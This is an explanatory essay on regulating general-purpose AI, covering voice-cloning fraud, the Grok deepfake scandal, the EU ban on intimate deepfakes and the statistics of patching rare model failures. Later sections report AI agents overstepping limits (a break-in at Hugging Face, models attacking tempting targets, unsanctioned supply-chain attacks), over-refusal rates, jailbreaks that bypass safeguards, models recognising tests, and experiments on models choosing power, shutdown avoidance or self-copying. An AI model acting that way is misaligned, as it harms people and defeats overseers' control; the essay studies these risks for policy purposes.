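# Regulating General-Purpose AI by Capability and Deployment or by Correcting Specific Failures

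## What can a rule for general-purpose AI be aimed at?

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) can perform many different tasks. A chatbot, for example, can write essays, computer code and business letters. Because a single system can do harm in many unrelated ways, a government that wants to regulate it has to decide what its rules should apply to. It can forbid or correct each failure as it comes to light, or it can regulate what such systems are able to do and the terms on which companies release them. Legislators have tried a good deal of both under the label "AI legislation". *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) counts more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The bills covered subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision-making software and AI systems that escape human control.

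### Models, products and failures

A general-purpose model is an AI model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many different products. Developers of earlier machine-learning models needed a new labelled dataset and a new model for every task; one model that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). The developer of a general-purpose model trains it on a very large body of data, and other companies then adapt it for their own uses. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes "significant generality" in its legal definition of a general-purpose model. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

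Customers use a system that a company has built around a model by adding a user interface, standing instructions, filters, account checks and perhaps a connection to a web browser or a phone line. The AI Act accordingly defines general-purpose AI systems separately from the models they are built on. The same model may be used in a tutoring app, a customer-service line and a programming tool. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that training fixes a model's abilities and every system built on it inherits them, though no single application reveals them all.

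A capability is something a model can do when someone competently tries to get it to, while a propensity is something it tends to do. A speech model that can imitate a stranger's voice but nearly always declines when asked has the capability but a low propensity to use it. An inspector who simply asks a few times will learn only about the propensity. Deployment means putting a model to use, inside or outside the developer, with particular users, tools, permissions and safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that keeps people from misusing a capability or keeps the model from acting outside its permitted scope. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent.

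An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, whether or not a customer was involved. Schwab and colleagues cite nineteen events in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, recorded these events across ten evaluation runs. A patch is a technical or legal correction aimed at one known failure. A failure-specific rule is a law or order that forbids or corrects one known kind of failure.

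### Before the harm or after it

Rules can aim to prevent harm or respond to it. Curl and Rozenshtein classify licensing, testing before release and restrictions on capability as preventive, and duties to report incidents or take down content as responsive. Liability is partly both, because courts award compensation after the harm, but the prospect of paying it makes companies more careful beforehand.

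Prevention is most valuable when harm is irreversible or happens too fast for a remedy to help. But it requires the regulator to predict harm, which is hard for a technology with so many applications, and a bad prediction blocks harmless uses. A responsive rule lets a government learn from what went wrong. Developers initially pay for prevention and usually pass the cost on to their customers, while under a responsive rule the victims bear the loss and must then seek compensation through courts that may be slow and expensive.

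A law's kind depends on when its duty begins, not on when the law was written. A parliament can write a rule after a scandal and still have it apply before the next product goes on sale.

Preventive rules usually sort products by purpose, which is difficult to do with general-purpose models. The AI Act sorts applications into four levels of risk, from prohibited to minimal, and Gstrein and colleagues observe that a model with no specific purpose does not fit easily into any of them. The EU therefore created separate obligations for such models, which Gstrein and colleagues describe as part of a shift from reactive to proactive governance.

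### One harm, six targets

Voice-cloning fraud involves several steps that a rule could target. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), defines voice cloning in its *Comment of the Federal Trade Commission* (2024) as "the creation of an artificial simulation of a person's voice". A scammer finds a recording of someone, clones the voice and telephones a relative to ask for money at once. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter’s voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports one recent case. A few seconds of audio and cheap consumer software are enough, according to Samoa News' *AI is supercharging money scams*. The same article gives the FBI's first count of AI-linked complaints, which was more than 22,000 in 2025, with losses of roughly $893 million. Those figures cover every sort of AI-linked fraud, and investment schemes account for $632 million of the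 losses, so they are a poor measure of voice-cloning fraud.

Here is what a legislator might write at each of six points. The italicized wording and its numbers are illustrative.

The first possible target is the harmful output, as in this rule: *No one may make or circulate a synthetic recording that listeners would take for a real, identifiable person, unless that person has agreed.* According to Mondaq's *Is This Real?*, US states are increasingly adopting similar laws, with both civil and criminal liability. The regulator needs the recording and some proof that it is synthetic and that the person did not consent, but doesn't have to show that anyone lost money. However, scam calls often leave no recording, and wording broad enough to cover scammers may also cover satirists. Curl and Rozenshtein note that federal courts have blocked election-deepfake laws in Hawaii and California for that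 kind of breadth.

A rule can instead start from a reported failure. For example, *a provider that learns of a clone made without consent must disable it within 48 hours, and must close the route by which the user made it.* This is a failure-specific rule, and it requires the provider to make a patch. Regulators wanted similar corrections after users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people. The evidence is easy to gather: a complaint, the provider's logs, and a repeat of the original attempt to see whether it now fails. The rule does not cover routes that nobody has reported yet.

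A use-based rule applies to particular applications of AI. For voice cloning, it would read: *No one may use a synthetic voice to pose as another person in order to obtain money or approve a payment.* Much of this is already law. The US telephone regulator, the Federal Communications Commission, brought AI-cloned voices under a 1991 statute on junk calls, as Swenson (2024) reported. In Ukraine, the ordinary criminal article on fraud can cover a cloned-voice call, but a lawyer quoted in UNN's *Mom, I urgently need money!* says the authorities must establish that the caller meant to take the money, knew the story was false, and by that deception caused the victim to pay. They must also find the caller, who may be anonymous or abroad. Even so, US prosecutors have charged three men over a $129 million scheme to impersonate executives with AI, according to WBAP's *From Fake CEO Calls To Garland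 Police Briefings* (2026). A use-based rule can also bind honest parties. For example, it might bar banks from accepting a voice as proof of identity, because attackers have used synthetic speech to get past voice-recognition checks (*V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)*, 2026).

A rule aimed at the conditions of deployment places a duty on a company that has done nothing fraudulent. Such a rule might read: *No company may offer voice cloning to the public until it has a technical means of confirming that the speaker agrees.* Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six products and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorised cloning. With those four, the researchers could "easily create" a clone from publicly accessible audio, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025). A regulator could gather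 evidence in the same way, by opening an account and trying to clone a voice without the speaker's consent. The FTC has considered a milder rule. It asked for comment on prohibiting firms from supplying services that they know, or have reason to know, someone is using for harmful impersonation. That rule would make a company answerable for what it knew about its customers, whereas a consent check applies to every customer from the start.

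A draft aimed at the model's capability might read: *A developer must test each model before release, and may not release one that can copy a stranger's voice from ten seconds of audio unless the regulator has approved its safeguards.* The ability to copy a voice from ten seconds of audio is a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which extra duties begin. The rule applies whatever product the developer plans. To enforce it, the regulator needs results from testers who tried hard to clone a voice, and probably access to the model itself. It must also decide which developer the rule applies to. The voice cloner in *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) is built on T5Gemma, a model that Google distributes, which became a voice cloner only through further training on speech.

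Last, a rule can be aimed at the developer. *Any company above a stated size that develops AI models must maintain a process for finding and reducing impersonation risks in all of them, and must report incidents.* Lawyers call this an entity-based rule because it applies to a company based on its size or activities, regardless of the model. The required process is a safety management system. To check compliance, the regulator reads internal records, interviews staff and sends in auditors. Which companies the rule covers depends on its trigger, a measurable fact such as revenue or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model). A small firm that makes only voice clones could fall below any trigger meant for the largest companies.

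| Target | Who must act | When | Evidence the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Whoever makes or circulates the recording | As soon as the recording exists | The recording, proof that it is synthetic, absence of consent |
| Reported failure | The provider of the cloning tool | After a report, by a deadline | The report, the provider's logs, a repeat attempt that fails |
| Use | The caller, or a business such as a bank | At the moment of use; punishment usually follows a loss | The caller's identity, intent and knowledge; a link between the deception and the payment. For a bank, its procedures |
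| Conditions of deployment | The company that offers the tool | Before the service opens and while it runs | Trial sign-ups, records of consent checks |
| Capability | The developer of the model | Before release | Results of determined testing, access to the model |
| Developer | Every company above the trigger | Continuously | Internal procedures, incident records, interviews, audits |

Existing rules mostly target conduct. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that prohibitions on what an actor does with a system were nearly four times as common as prohibitions on what a system can do. They conclude that enforcement in these jurisdictions comes only after harm has occurred. Only 22 percent of all the provisions they mapped were in binding law.

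### The case for each approach

The argument for correcting failures one at a time starts with the observation that no one can tell how dangerous a general-purpose model is by examining the model alone. Curl and Rozenshtein, who endorse neither approach, compare such a model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on its application. The ability that writes a fraudulent email also writes an honest advertisement, and voice cloning has medical uses as well as criminal ones. Restricting an ability because of predicted harm therefore gives up its good uses along with the bad. After a failure, legislators know what happened, who did it, and who could have prevented it at the lowest cost, which in a case of deliberate misuse may be the user. If they write a mistaken rule, its effects are narrow. Preventive regulators must define "safe enough" for systems that fail in unpredictable ways, and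 developers may learn to pass the required tests without making anything safer. Existing law also already covers some misuse, such as fraud committed with a cloned voice.

Supporters of regulating capability and deployment reply that the failures have a common source. A developer's training decisions determine what hundreds of later products can do, so a government that corrects products one by one repeats the same work without addressing the cause. The possible failures also far outnumber the frontier developers. Waiting for failures assumes that society can absorb the harm and learn from it, which may be true of a fraudulent bank transfer but is a risky assumption for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or help with a biological weapon. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, adds that narrow rules work badly even in combination. Each interest group focuses on the harm that concerns it,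 the restrictions accumulate, and no one lobbies for the benefits they cut off. The rules also miss dangers that don't involve a product launch, such as losing control of a model that the developer uses only internally. He also argues that as agents act more autonomously, it becomes harder to trace a harm to a user or developer who should answer for it.

Leicht supports this position only in part. He objects to regulating AI as a product at all, an objection that would apply to many conditions of deployment, and he would rather have rules on developers and on inputs such as data and computing power. He also concedes that "there will be some scams" under his approach. People who want government to act early can therefore still disagree about where it should act. They disagree most sharply over capability and deployment, which are often mentioned together.

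Capability and deployment are separate targets. A hospital might run a voice-cloning model on a closed network so that clinicians can give patients who are losing their speech a copy of their own voice. The risk of fraud there is small. If the same model were on a public website with anonymous accounts and a connection to a telephone dialler, the risk would be high, but a capability test would give the same result in both places.

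Even a single service can contain both situations. The company behind *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish speech system, keeps the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) to itself and offers two kinds of voice clone. For a professional clone, the speaker must read a text live, and the software compares the voice with the recording. For an instant clone, the company admits that the only safeguard against misuse is the user's own statement of consent. A rule on deployment could close that gap without changing the model.

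A regulator can impose safeguards through a single order to a developer while that developer still controls access to its model. The developers of T5Gemma-TTS published their trained model for academic research, and they urge anyone who builds on it to consider watermarks, consent checks and limits on deployment. To make those measures compulsory now, a regulator would have to find everyone who had downloaded the model. A single order to the developers could have worked only before publication.

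## What does regulating one failure at a time do well?

A rule against one kind of failure usually starts with a harm that the public can see. Once enough people agree that it was wrong, legislators ban that particular thing, and a regulator or court enforces the ban. The scandal over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok reached all of these stages in 2026. Some stages took days, and one was still unfinished in the autumn.

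### The Grok case

Grok runs inside X (formerly Twitter) and as a separate app. Just before Christmas 2025 it gained an "edit image" button, which let users alter any picture on X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. People used it to undress strangers in photographs by asking for them to be shown in underwear, a bikini or transparent clothing, and Grok could post the result publicly. Fedorczyk's *Chatbot-driven sexual abuse?* describes images of children as young as eleven and of women tied up, gagged or covered in blood. Grok's developer, xAI, had earlier warnings. Grok's video generator had produced sexual deepfakes (realistic AI fakes) of celebrities when it launched, and victims had complained before the scandal broke.

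Elon Musk, who owns X and xAI, first put the responsibility on users, saying on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X repeated the warning a day later. On 5 January Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted X and gave it until 9 January to explain itself. On 9 January Grok limited image generation to paying subscribers, who could still use it to undress women in images, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Grok Nudify Controversy* (2026) notes. Indonesia and Malaysia restricted access to Grok that weekend, and Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

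X soon went further and said that Grok would stop producing undressed images of real people in places where that is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). On 15 January Ofcom called X's changes a "welcome development" but kept its investigation open, as CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* reports.

Regulators did all this with laws they already had. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once notified. Ofcom can fine a company that fails to do this and, if the failure continues, ask a court to restrict access to the platform. Other authorities applied different laws to the same images. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office opened an investigation. Tauchnitz's *The Grok Scandal Forces Reckoning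 on AI, Consent and Gendered Harms* reports that Canada's privacy regulator widened an existing investigation and that EU regulators opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* mentions that French prosecutors began an investigation too. After the scandal, the UK also announced that it would bring into force an offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes without consent, which Parliament had passed in 2025.

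The formal process slowed down after January. On 14 October Ofcom announced that it had gathered its evidence and would determine whether X had complied with the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think X did not, it must issue a provisional decision and hear X's reply before making a final one. This takes time partly because a company has a legal right to answer the case against it.

The investigation did have practical results along the way. Ofcom found that accounts without an age check could still open some pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom could not investigate images made in the separate Grok app, because the Online Safety Act does not fully cover chatbots. The app's developer (now called SpaceXAI) still restricted the app after Ofcom contacted the company, and blocked images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. How well Grok's restrictions work is less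 certain. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented.

### The EU's ban on intimate deepfakes

The EU was already revising its AI Act, mainly to simplify it, and legislators used the revision to ban the practice. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement around 7 May, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. The Parliament approved the changes on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), and the Council, which represents the member states, did so on 29 June (Radel-Cormann, *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, 2026). The revision entered into force on 27 July (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), and companies had until 2 December to comply with the ban.

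| Step | Dates in 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom's first contact with X to Grok's paid-only restriction | 5 to 9 January | 4 days |
| First contact to formal investigation | 5 to 12 January | 7 days |
| First contact to provisional agreement on an EU ban | 5 January to about 7 May | About 4 months |
| Provisional agreement to law in force | About 7 May to 27 July | About 12 weeks |
| Law in force to first day of the ban | 27 July to 2 December | About 18 weeks |
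| Ofcom's formal investigation, still without a provisional decision | 12 January to 14 October | 9 months |

The AI Act's ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. The operative text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), applies to a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) if the system's purpose is to make such material. It also applies if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct reported misuse. The second condition matters for general-purpose AI because it covers a chatbot built for other purposes. By contrast, when the UK government announced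 plans to ban "nudification" tools, observers asked whether the ban would cover multi-purpose systems such as Grok (Burton, *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*).

A user breaks the EU rule only by using a system in order to make the forbidden material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

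The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) lists safeguards that a provider might use, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely.

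The law probably does not cover many of the images in the scandal that prompted it. It excludes partly nude pictures in which no intimate parts are visible, and many of Grok's images showed people in bikinis or underwear. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* mentions one such image, a fake of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, among those that caused the outrage. After Ofcom approached SpaceXAI, the company put a block on its separate app that goes further than the EU's law in this respect.

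Enforcement began unevenly. National authorities supervise most systems, and the European Commission supervises those embedded in the largest platforms. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. One day is too short to judge a ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the national regulators that the AI Act requires, fifteen months after the deadline, and appointments in eleven other countries were temporary.

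Models that anyone can download are harder to control. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a person who removes the safeguards from such a model becomes responsible for the result as if it were a new system. The original developer therefore does not have to answer for every later alteration.

### Two American examples

Before the Grok scandal, the United States had already passed the Take It Down Act, a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI deepfakes. The law applies whichever tool made the image. The EU's ban applies to the tool itself, even if nobody has published anything yet.

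The second example concerns companion chatbots, which people use for friendship, romance or role-play. Megan Garcia sued for wrongful death after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.AI's role-playing chatbot, died by suicide. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*. Garcia could sue without an AI-specific law because wrongful death has long been grounds for a lawsuit. But a settlement ends a case without a verdict on fault, so other chatbot companies still have no ruling from it on what the law requires of them.

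In 2025, while the case was still open, New York and California passed laws requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. These laws address one known danger without regulating the rest of what a chatbot can do.

### Why narrow rules can work

The regulators who acted in January had the images and the complaints, and they knew which product had made the images, so they did not have to forecast anything.

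Regulators also did not have to persuade anyone that child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images were wrong. Only the method of making them was new, so regulators could extend existing prohibitions without the usual argument about safety and innovation. Just Security attributes the speed of the response to this existing agreement.

Tauchnitz writes, however, that although most people see these images as a serious moral wrong, the law still deals with them mainly through privacy, defamation and platform liability, which fit badly when an image is synthetic and several parties contributed to it. The UK's unused offence supports her point. Despite agreement that the images were wrong, the government brought the statute into force only after a public scandal.

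A narrow rule also places few restrictions on honest users. The EU's ban leaves out cartoons, images that the subject has explicitly consented to, and clothing try-on apps that expose no intimate parts, and it allows for medical uses. Someone who uses a badly safeguarded chatbot for a lawful purpose does nothing wrong, and the provider of a general-purpose system has to take only "reasonable and adequate" measures. A ban on editing photographs of people would have been simpler to write, but it would have stopped much ordinary work.

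Finally, courts can apply rules of this kind. A judge can decide from evidence whether a person is identifiable, whether an image shows intimate parts and whether the person consented. Individuals can also enforce the EU's ban in court, according to The Brussels Times. The second case against providers will be harder to judge, because someone must decide which safeguards are adequate. The Commission's guidelines on the bans were still a draft when the bans took effect, with comments open until 8 January 2027. I therefore expect early cases to be easier against dedicated undressing apps than against general chatbots.

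### Removing images while the generator keeps running

Just Security argues that rules about content are no longer enough. Platform law is based on the assumption that users make content and platforms store and spread it. In that case, a platform can delete an illegal post and ban the person responsible. But when Grok makes the image, deleting it leaves the system that produced it in place.

Moderators can act only after a harmful image exists, when the harm has already begun. Each new image adds to their work, but a user can make one with a short request. As long as the generator produces these images on request, moderators will have to keep removing them.

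Just Security makes a similar objection to X's decision to block requests only in certain countries. Someone elsewhere can make a fake image of a woman in Britain, and it can circulate there within minutes. A user in Britain can also disguise their location. Just Security therefore wants X to apply the block worldwide, and regulators to govern what models can do. When the ban began, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, similarly said that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough", according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*.

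This is a good argument against relying on takedowns and punishing users. Musk first responded that way, but within two weeks X had to restrict the generator as well. Removal is still useful because images also come from downloaded models that no provider controls. In September Ofcom (2026) warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

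The Grok case is a weak argument against regulating one harm at a time, because a rule about one harm can apply to an image generator as well as to the images it produces. In Just Security's account, regulators began with a specific harm, rather than a moratorium or a broad definition of AI, and came to ask whether a company should offer the ability to produce that harm without safeguards. Just Security contrasts this fast track with slow negotiations over broader risks such as job losses, and predicts that here "regulators will increasingly govern capabilities directly rather than outputs".

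The dates support only part of the claim about speed. X made changes within days under pressure from regulators and the public, and the EU had a ban in effect eleven months after Ofcom's first contact. But Ofcom's own case had not produced even a provisional finding after nine months. The EU's response also looks slower when measured from an earlier starting point. Fedorczyk writes that sexual deepfakes have been spreading since at least 2016, about ten years before the ban. Legislators could have banned undressing apps well before Grok, since the harm was already visible and few people defended it.

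The response to this harm moved from individual images to the products that generate them, but it did not limit the models' underlying capability. The measures that regulators obtained from X and SpaceXAI restrict what users can get from Grok, though the model may still be able to make the images. OpenAI and Google also block requests for nude images of a person, but Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. According to the EU's preamble, the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. The ban instead regulates deployment by requiring safeguards before a provider puts a system on the market.

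Just Security expects regulators to treat other abilities the same way, including writing malware, impersonating individuals, producing targeted disinformation and giving instructions for dangerous substances. This seems plausible for malware and impersonation, which the law already recognises as harmful. People disagree much more about what counts as disinformation, so regulators would lack the consensus that made the Grok response quick. People largely agree about dangerous substances, but the first incident could kill too many people for regulators to wait for it.

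### A law built around protected interests

A legal scholar writing in Homeland Security News Wire argues that laws like the Take It Down Act are crucial but together form a patchwork. To keep the focus on harm without a new statute for each technology, the scholar proposes that legislators start with the interests AI can threaten, such as privacy, autonomy, equality and safety, and derive duties from them that apply across different systems and organisations.

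Grok's images would count as violations of privacy and perhaps of safety. Garcia's case would probably fall under both safety and autonomy, which on this account includes protection against systems that encourage unhealthy dependence. The scholar also cites a harm to security, the intrusion by OpenAI's models into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. A single framework could therefore cover three events that now fall under very different laws, and it would not become obsolete when the next kind of product appeared.

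Broad interests lack the precision that makes narrow rules easy to enforce. A judge can tell whether an image shows intimate parts much more easily than whether a teenager's attachment to a chatbot has become unhealthy, and it is harder still for a company to predict where a court will draw that line. The EU needed a long list of exclusions to protect one interest from one kind of image. A general duty to protect autonomy would need many more, or courts would have to work them out case by case. The proposal may be more useful as a guide for legislators deciding which narrow rules to write next, since they could then act on a known danger in a new product before that product causes a scandal.

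## Why can a corrected failure return in another form?

A corrected failure may return when someone asks in a different way, because developers have to correct the model indirectly. A model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and developers can rarely say which ones produced a particular bad answer. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the faulty line and rewrite it. X restricted Grok's image generator within two weeks, but users can still get around similar blocks at OpenAI and Google.

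### What a patch changes

Developers patch a model by training it further, filtering its inputs and outputs, or withdrawing a feature. To train it further, the developer collects examples of the bad request, pairs them with the answer it wants, and trains the model until it gives that answer more often. OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. It added examples near the line between refusing and answering, where earlier models had done badly.

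OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that on harmless biology requests, the flagship model, Sol, avoided a needless refusal 98.9 percent of the time, up from 91.7 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. On the most severe biology requests, Sol responded safely 94.3 percent of the time, down from 95.8 percent. The card doesn't establish that one change caused the other, but a developer that relaxes refusals to help honest users can undo part of an earlier safety improvement.

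A filter is a separate program that checks the user's request or the model's answer and can block either. A developer can change a filter without retraining the model, so a filter is often the quicker repair, but it also blocks some legitimate work. Sol also has classifiers (programs that sort activity into safe and unsafe) that monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI says Sol's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on previous models, and it lets users retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

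Withdrawing a feature protects against requests that nobody foresaw, but lawful users lose the feature too. X's paid-only restriction on Grok was a partial withdrawal. OpenAI restricted a feature before any public failure when it prepared to release Astra, its next flagship. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that only a small group of testers will get the model's advanced cybersecurity functions at first.

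When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tries the attack again. It also reran old jailbreaks against Astra to check that earlier repairs still held. If an attack fails when repeated, that is good evidence that it no longer works, but much weaker evidence that attacks nobody has tried would also fail.

### Why the ability survives

Suppose a model learns chemistry from its training data, and the developer then trains it to refuse dangerous chemistry questions. The later training makes the model less likely to answer them, but the capability can stay almost intact because the same knowledge helps the model answer a student's homework question.

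The best evidence for this comes from safeguard testing. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reports finding at least one universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it tested. With these attacks, its testers got forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The answers would have been poor if refusal training had erased the knowledge.

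OpenAI also sells access to the same level of ability with different refusal behavior. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialist model, "High" for cybersecurity capability, the same level as Sol. "High" is a broad band, so the two models may still differ in skill. But a regulator who judged them by their refusals would probably see a larger gap in capability than OpenAI's ratings show.

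Trained refusals are also easy to remove from a model that anyone can download. Developers can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can work without removing harmless abilities, but says it is unclear how precise or effective the technique will be in practice.

A repair can work while a related problem remains, as happened with OpenAI's Astra. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation those agents had been running, and added tempting targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, went after those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. On 28 September the UK AI Security Institute reported on a different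 simulation, in which Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other organisations rely on) more often than earlier OpenAI models. The two tests used different settings, so both results can be right, and they don't show that correcting one behaviour caused the other. But a perfect score on a test modelled on one incident is weak evidence that a model won't cause a different one.

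### How rare failures add up

Suppose a model has a failure with a probability of 1 in 10 million per query. A developer who runs 100,000 test queries has about a 1 percent chance of seeing it (1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^100,000). If the public then sends a billion queries, the developer should expect the failure about 100 times. The testers may have done nothing wrong, since the public sent 10,000 times as many queries as they did.

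Now suppose the model has 1,000 different failures, each equally rare. Together they occur once in every 10,000 queries, or 100,000 times in a billion. The 100,000-query test will find about ten. If the developer fixes all ten perfectly, it removes 1 percent of the total, and users still encounter about 99,000 failures per billion queries. A second test of the same size would find roughly ten more, nearly all of them new, so the repairs would look to an outsider as if they had failed, even though they all worked.

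If one failure instead accounts for 90 percent of the total, the same test should produce it about nine times. The developer will almost certainly find it, and fixing it removes 90 percent of the problem. How much a patch achieves therefore depends on how concentrated the failures are, which nobody knows for certain beforehand.

Some real failures, unlike these, share a cause, so one round of training may fix several at once. A patch may also stop a real failure only some of the time.

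A test that finds no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent queries is (1 − p)^n. Setting that equal to 5 percent and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n. This result, known as the rule of three, means that n queries without a failure show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. After 100,000 queries without a failure, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion queries. To show with the same confidence that a failure is rarer than 1 in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million queries without one.

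The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble real ones and that the tester recognises every failure. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most safety tests cover too little and don't represent real use, and that models can generally recognise them as tests. They propose taking real conversations with an older model, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply.

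OpenAI now uses this method before releases. For Sol, it predicted that about 8.6 in every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy before any filter acted on them. The method seems to be good at showing whether failure rates are rising or falling. According to the researchers' online post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, it correctly predicted the direction of change 92 percent of the time for categories whose rates changed by at least half. It is much less useful for very rare failures. According to a reposted summary, *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), it can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The 1-in-10-million failure above is fifty times rarer than that limit.

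These rates don't measure how bad a failure is. Suppose one mistake costs someone $10 and happens 100,000 times, while another costs $1 million and happens 100 times. The first does $1 million of damage and the second does $100 million. Fixing the first would remove 99.9 percent of the failures but only about 1 percent of the damage. The imbalance is worse for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could matter more than every other failure combined.

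### Forecasting failures that testers haven't seen

Developers who can't ask a billion test questions can try to estimate what would happen if they did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that a model's answer to the same question can vary, so a query that is refused once may get a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. This shows how close each query came to producing the behaviour, while an ordinary test records only whether the behaviour appeared.

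The researchers measure this probability for a few hundred or a thousand queries, then use the most dangerous ones to estimate how dangerous the worst query would be in a much larger set. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Among the most dangerous queries, the score that only one query in n exceeds tends to rise in a straight line with log n. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores and extend it. With 1,000 test queries, they can estimate how dangerous the one-in-100,000 query would be without having seen it.

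The researchers tested their forecasting method on Anthropic's Claude models, using requests for help making ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A model with its refusals removed wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could check their forecasts against a much larger set. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86 percent of the misuse forecasts. That is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1 percent could mean anything from 0.1 to 10 percent, but the older approach of counting failures would often have given an estimate of zero.

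The forecasts were also much better than those from a simpler statistical model, which assumed that the scores followed a bell curve. For behaviour that hadn't appeared in the test, the researchers' estimates of how many queries would regularly produce it were typically off by a factor of six or seven, while the simpler model's were off by a factor of thousands. Forecasts for the most dangerous query were too low 34 percent of the time with the new method and 72 percent with the simpler one. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready.

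Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk could be high even when no single query was especially dangerous. If each of 1,000 queries has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 63 percent. A developer could therefore patch the few most dangerous queries and leave most of the risk in place.

They ran a second experiment on models acting against their users' wishes. They wrote 100,000 sets of standing instructions for Claude, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler forecasting model. They caution that a model's multiple-choice answers may not match what it does in open-ended work.

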